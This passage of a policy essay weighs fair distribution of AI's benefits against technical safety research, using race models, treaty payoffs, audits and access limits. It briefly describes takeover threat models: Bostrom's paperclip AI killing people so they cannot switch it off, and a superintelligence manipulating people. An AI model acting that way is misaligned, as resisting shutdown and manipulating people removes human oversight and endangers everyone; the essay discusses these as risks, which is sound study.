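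Some wrongs cause little harm. If one company used AI to run a country wisely but without anybody's consent, its citizens could be better off and still have a complaint. Cost-benefit comparisons tend to leave out such complaints. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

Philosophers also disagree about how much we owe people who don't yet exist. Floris (2026) argues that the rights of people in the distant future are less stringent than those of people alive now, other things equal, but that respecting them should still be a key moral priority. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer worries that prioritizing future people may come at the expense of those in need today. This conflict is less sharp for AI risk, because an AI catastrophe could also kill the people who need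 help now.

### The case for putting distribution first

A safety method protects people only if developers use it. The research in the donor's example was worth 0.01 points on the assumption that companies would adopt its results. If there were only a 20% chance that they would, it would be worth 0.002 points, the same as the campaign. But this is mostly an argument for regulation, since a law requiring every developer to run a certain test would solve the adoption problem without changing anyone's income. Researchers can also make a method easy enough to use that even a hurried company will adopt it. Of the ways to reduce inequality, prize sharing would help most directly, because in most of the race models it weakens the reason to skip precautions.

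A controllable AI can still serve a few people at everyone else's expense. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gain power and wealth. They expect a "rogue human" with AI's help to do harm long before a rogue AI could. If they are right, technical safety would not remove the main danger. But a fair outcome also requires technical safety, because people cannot share the benefits of a system that nobody can control.

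A more ambitious argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are greedy, reckless or badly governed, so a better society would hardly need a separate field for extinction risk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss a general version of this, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. They reply that someone still has to study the disasters to find out which human failings matter. They also describe researchers who each act reasonably but whose separate discoveries are dangerous in combination, a danger that an income tax would not prevent.

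The last argument for priority is that countries may refuse an agreement on AI that they consider unfair. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. It adds that rich countries write the standards and poorer ones bear the cost of complying with them. The count is weak evidence of resentment, since some countries may not have been interested. Some proposals would make joining more attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of possible treaties, suggests that a share of AI resources and technology could persuade states behind the frontier to join. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would direct part of the returns from advanced AI towards global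 benefits.

However, the country whose participation matters most might reject equal terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty between a leader in AI and a laggard. Suppose an equal treaty is worth 1 to each of them, winning the race is worth 2, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.12 to the leader, so it would refuse an equal treaty. Racing is worth only 0.28 to the laggard, so both would gain from a treaty worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the laggard. If the chance of catastrophe were 40%, racing would be worth 0.96 to the leader, and it would accept equal terms.

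*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to how far the leading state is ahead of the next. Generous terms for poorer countries could help a treaty gain wide membership, but the agreement between the two front runners may have to favour the stronger one. Technical research can help convince the leading state that the race is dangerous, which could do as much to secure a treaty as either set of terms.

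### The case for putting technical safety first

The clearest argument against giving distribution priority is that it would improve safety only indirectly. A tax reform has to change trust or political power, which has to change policy, which then has to change what a few companies do. Technical research works on the dangerous system itself, but it also depends on an uncertain step. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that experiments on today's models reduce catastrophic risk from future ones only if the lessons carry over. Methods for understanding one kind of model, for example, may not work on its successors. The objection still has force because distribution depends on several uncertain steps rather than one, but the difference is one of degree.

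The effect of equality on safety also depends on which inequality a policy reduces. Narrowing the gap between the leading developers can make a race more dangerous, while dividing the prize usually makes it safer. A supporter of distributional justice can accept this and choose policies accordingly. That works if they want prize sharing or a broader say over AI, but it helps less if they want distributional justice in general to take priority, because that includes policies whose effect on the danger is unknown.

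Reform may also arrive too late. In the scenario that Gan's model borrows, a racing industry goes from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. Even after a successful reform, trust between citizens would probably take much longer than that to recover. If the danger were spread evenly over the next twenty years and a reform took ten years to work, it could reduce only the half of the risk that remained. This is a strong reason not to rely on reducing income inequality in general. It is a weaker objection to a contract between six companies, which lawyers could draft in months, and technical research can also be slow.

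Finally, linking safety to redistribution could divide the people who support safety. Suppose 60 of 100 senators want compulsory audits of AI models and 45 want a wealth tax. If senators vote only for bills they fully support, a bill with both measures gets at most 45 votes, and the audits fail.

On the other hand, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI's harms in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that those about jobs had more potential to mobilise people than those about extinction. A movement that talked about jobs might therefore gain more supporters than it lost. But the researchers did not test proposals to tax the rich. A campaign could talk about both jobs and extinction and still put audits and taxes in separate bills. Separate bills seem safer unless the votes for one depend on the other.

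### Present harms and extinction

Much of this disagreement goes back to May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a Center for AI Safety statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar and colleagues replied that AI's existing harms and the inequality it was sure to worsen deserved priority. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off. They also suspected that the rules industry leaders were asking for would strengthen those leaders, and argued that people who want to profit from AI should not expect the public to trust them to protect it from AI's dangers.

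The argument about urgency has weakened since then. By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and few people would propose that for a technology they thought was decades away. The suspicion about self-interested rules does not depend on timing and remains reasonable. Lazar and colleagues also wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and prepare for new ones, so they never argued that society should ignore catastrophe. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the institutions around it, can limit its current and potential dangers.

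Richards and colleagues were more doubtful that AI could cause extinction. They argued that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and that a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, with many chances to stop. Swoboda and colleagues replied that a superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. The gradual disempowerment scenario suggests another answer. Each step towards an automated economy would be profitable for the company that took it, so people might miss every chance to stop without anyone deciding to automate the whole economy.

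The distribution of wealth could affect the risk from misaligned AI if it influences how many companies try to build a dangerous system and how much care they take. Many people who worry about misaligned AI think distribution is irrelevant, which is correct once such a system exists. In a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, an AI with the sole goal of making paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms. It would do this however equally wealth was distributed.

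*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of catastrophe "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In the main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance and fake news have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and governments too divided to cooperate drift into war.

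In this scenario, inequality helps cause the catastrophe, so reducing it is safety work. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should give as much attention to accumulating harms as to superintelligence. The scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but equal attention would make sense only if work on each path did about as much good. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that past societies have recovered from collapses. The reply is that today's world is far more interconnected, which makes a global collapse more likely but does not show that the survivors could never rebuild. The practical advice is more convincing. It combines central control over the most advanced systems with many separate bodies that watch for trouble in particular sectors and share what they find.

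Harding and Kirk-Giannini would remove the boundary between the two camps. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they want people to rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. Work on catastrophes would get no automatic priority, and they suspect it would not rank above other work.

Their rule could easily produce the opposite result. If the catastrophe in the donor's example meant the death of all 8.2 billion people, cutting its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 820,000 lives on average, at about $122 each. A price that low is a reason to distrust the inputs. But even if the research were a thousand times less effective, each life saved would cost about $122,000, far below the $7 million that American agencies are willing to spend to save one. Anyone who applies this rule and still ranks catastrophes low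 must believe that the danger is tiny or that research can hardly affect it.

Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found the same charge largely unsupported for institutions. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

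One governor is a small sample, and one of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as open for institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

### Measures that serve both aims, and conflicts between them

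Some measures would make AI both fairer and safer, so people can support them without settling which aim comes first.

| Measure | Benefit for fairness | Benefit for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Prize sharing through a fund that rivals control jointly | Spreads the profits from AI | Weakens the motive to race |
| Outside audits, paid for by a levy on developers | Charges those who profit from the risk | Can find dangerous flaws before release |
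| Several independent approvals for military uses | Makes it harder for a small group to seize power | Adds a check on reckless use |
| Removing harmful material from training data | Reduces hateful output | Reduces instructions for weapons |
| An international safety laboratory with members from poorer countries | Spreads expertise and influence | Spreads safety methods |

The fourth measure comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data.

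Distributional justice and technical safety conflict most sharply over access. Fairness is a reason to give everyone the best AI, but some of its abilities are dangerous if misused. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead. They warn that AI increases the number of potential attackers by giving ordinary people expert knowledge. If one person in 100 million would use such a system to start a pandemic, the expected number of such people would be 0.0001 among 10,000 researchers with access and ten among a billion users.

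Governments can avoid part of this conflict by sharing what a dangerous system produces rather than the system itself. A country needs vaccines more than it needs a model that can design both vaccines and viruses, and its scientists could apply for access to the model under the same checks as scientists elsewhere. Permission is often not the main obstacle to using ordinary AI services, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* calls for financing, technical support and investment in the infrastructure that different parts of the world need to run them. But whoever controls access to the dangerous systems would still have a good deal of power over everyone who had to request it.

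Richards and colleagues see a similar problem with limits on publishing AI models and the data behind them. Such limits make sense if the aim is to stop AI from escaping human control, but they can make it harder to scrutinise companies and prevent monopolies. A regulator could require companies to open their models to approved auditors without releasing them publicly. This would solve much of the scrutiny problem, but it wouldn't help a small competitor that wanted to build on the same model.

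Safety rules can also favour large companies because compliance costs money. A $10 million evaluation would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Exempting small developers would be fairer but could leave a dangerous gap. When Newsom vetoed the California bill, he objected that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that could do as much damage. Public money for evaluations would let small companies and poorer countries meet the same standard as everyone else.

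Subsidies would be the wrong remedy if having more developers increased the danger, as it does in most of the race models. A government that accepted those models could allow only a few companies to build the most advanced systems and cap what they earned, as many governments do with electricity networks. That would limit the race and the owners' profits, but the regulator would have to stand up to a handful of companies that the country could not easily replace.
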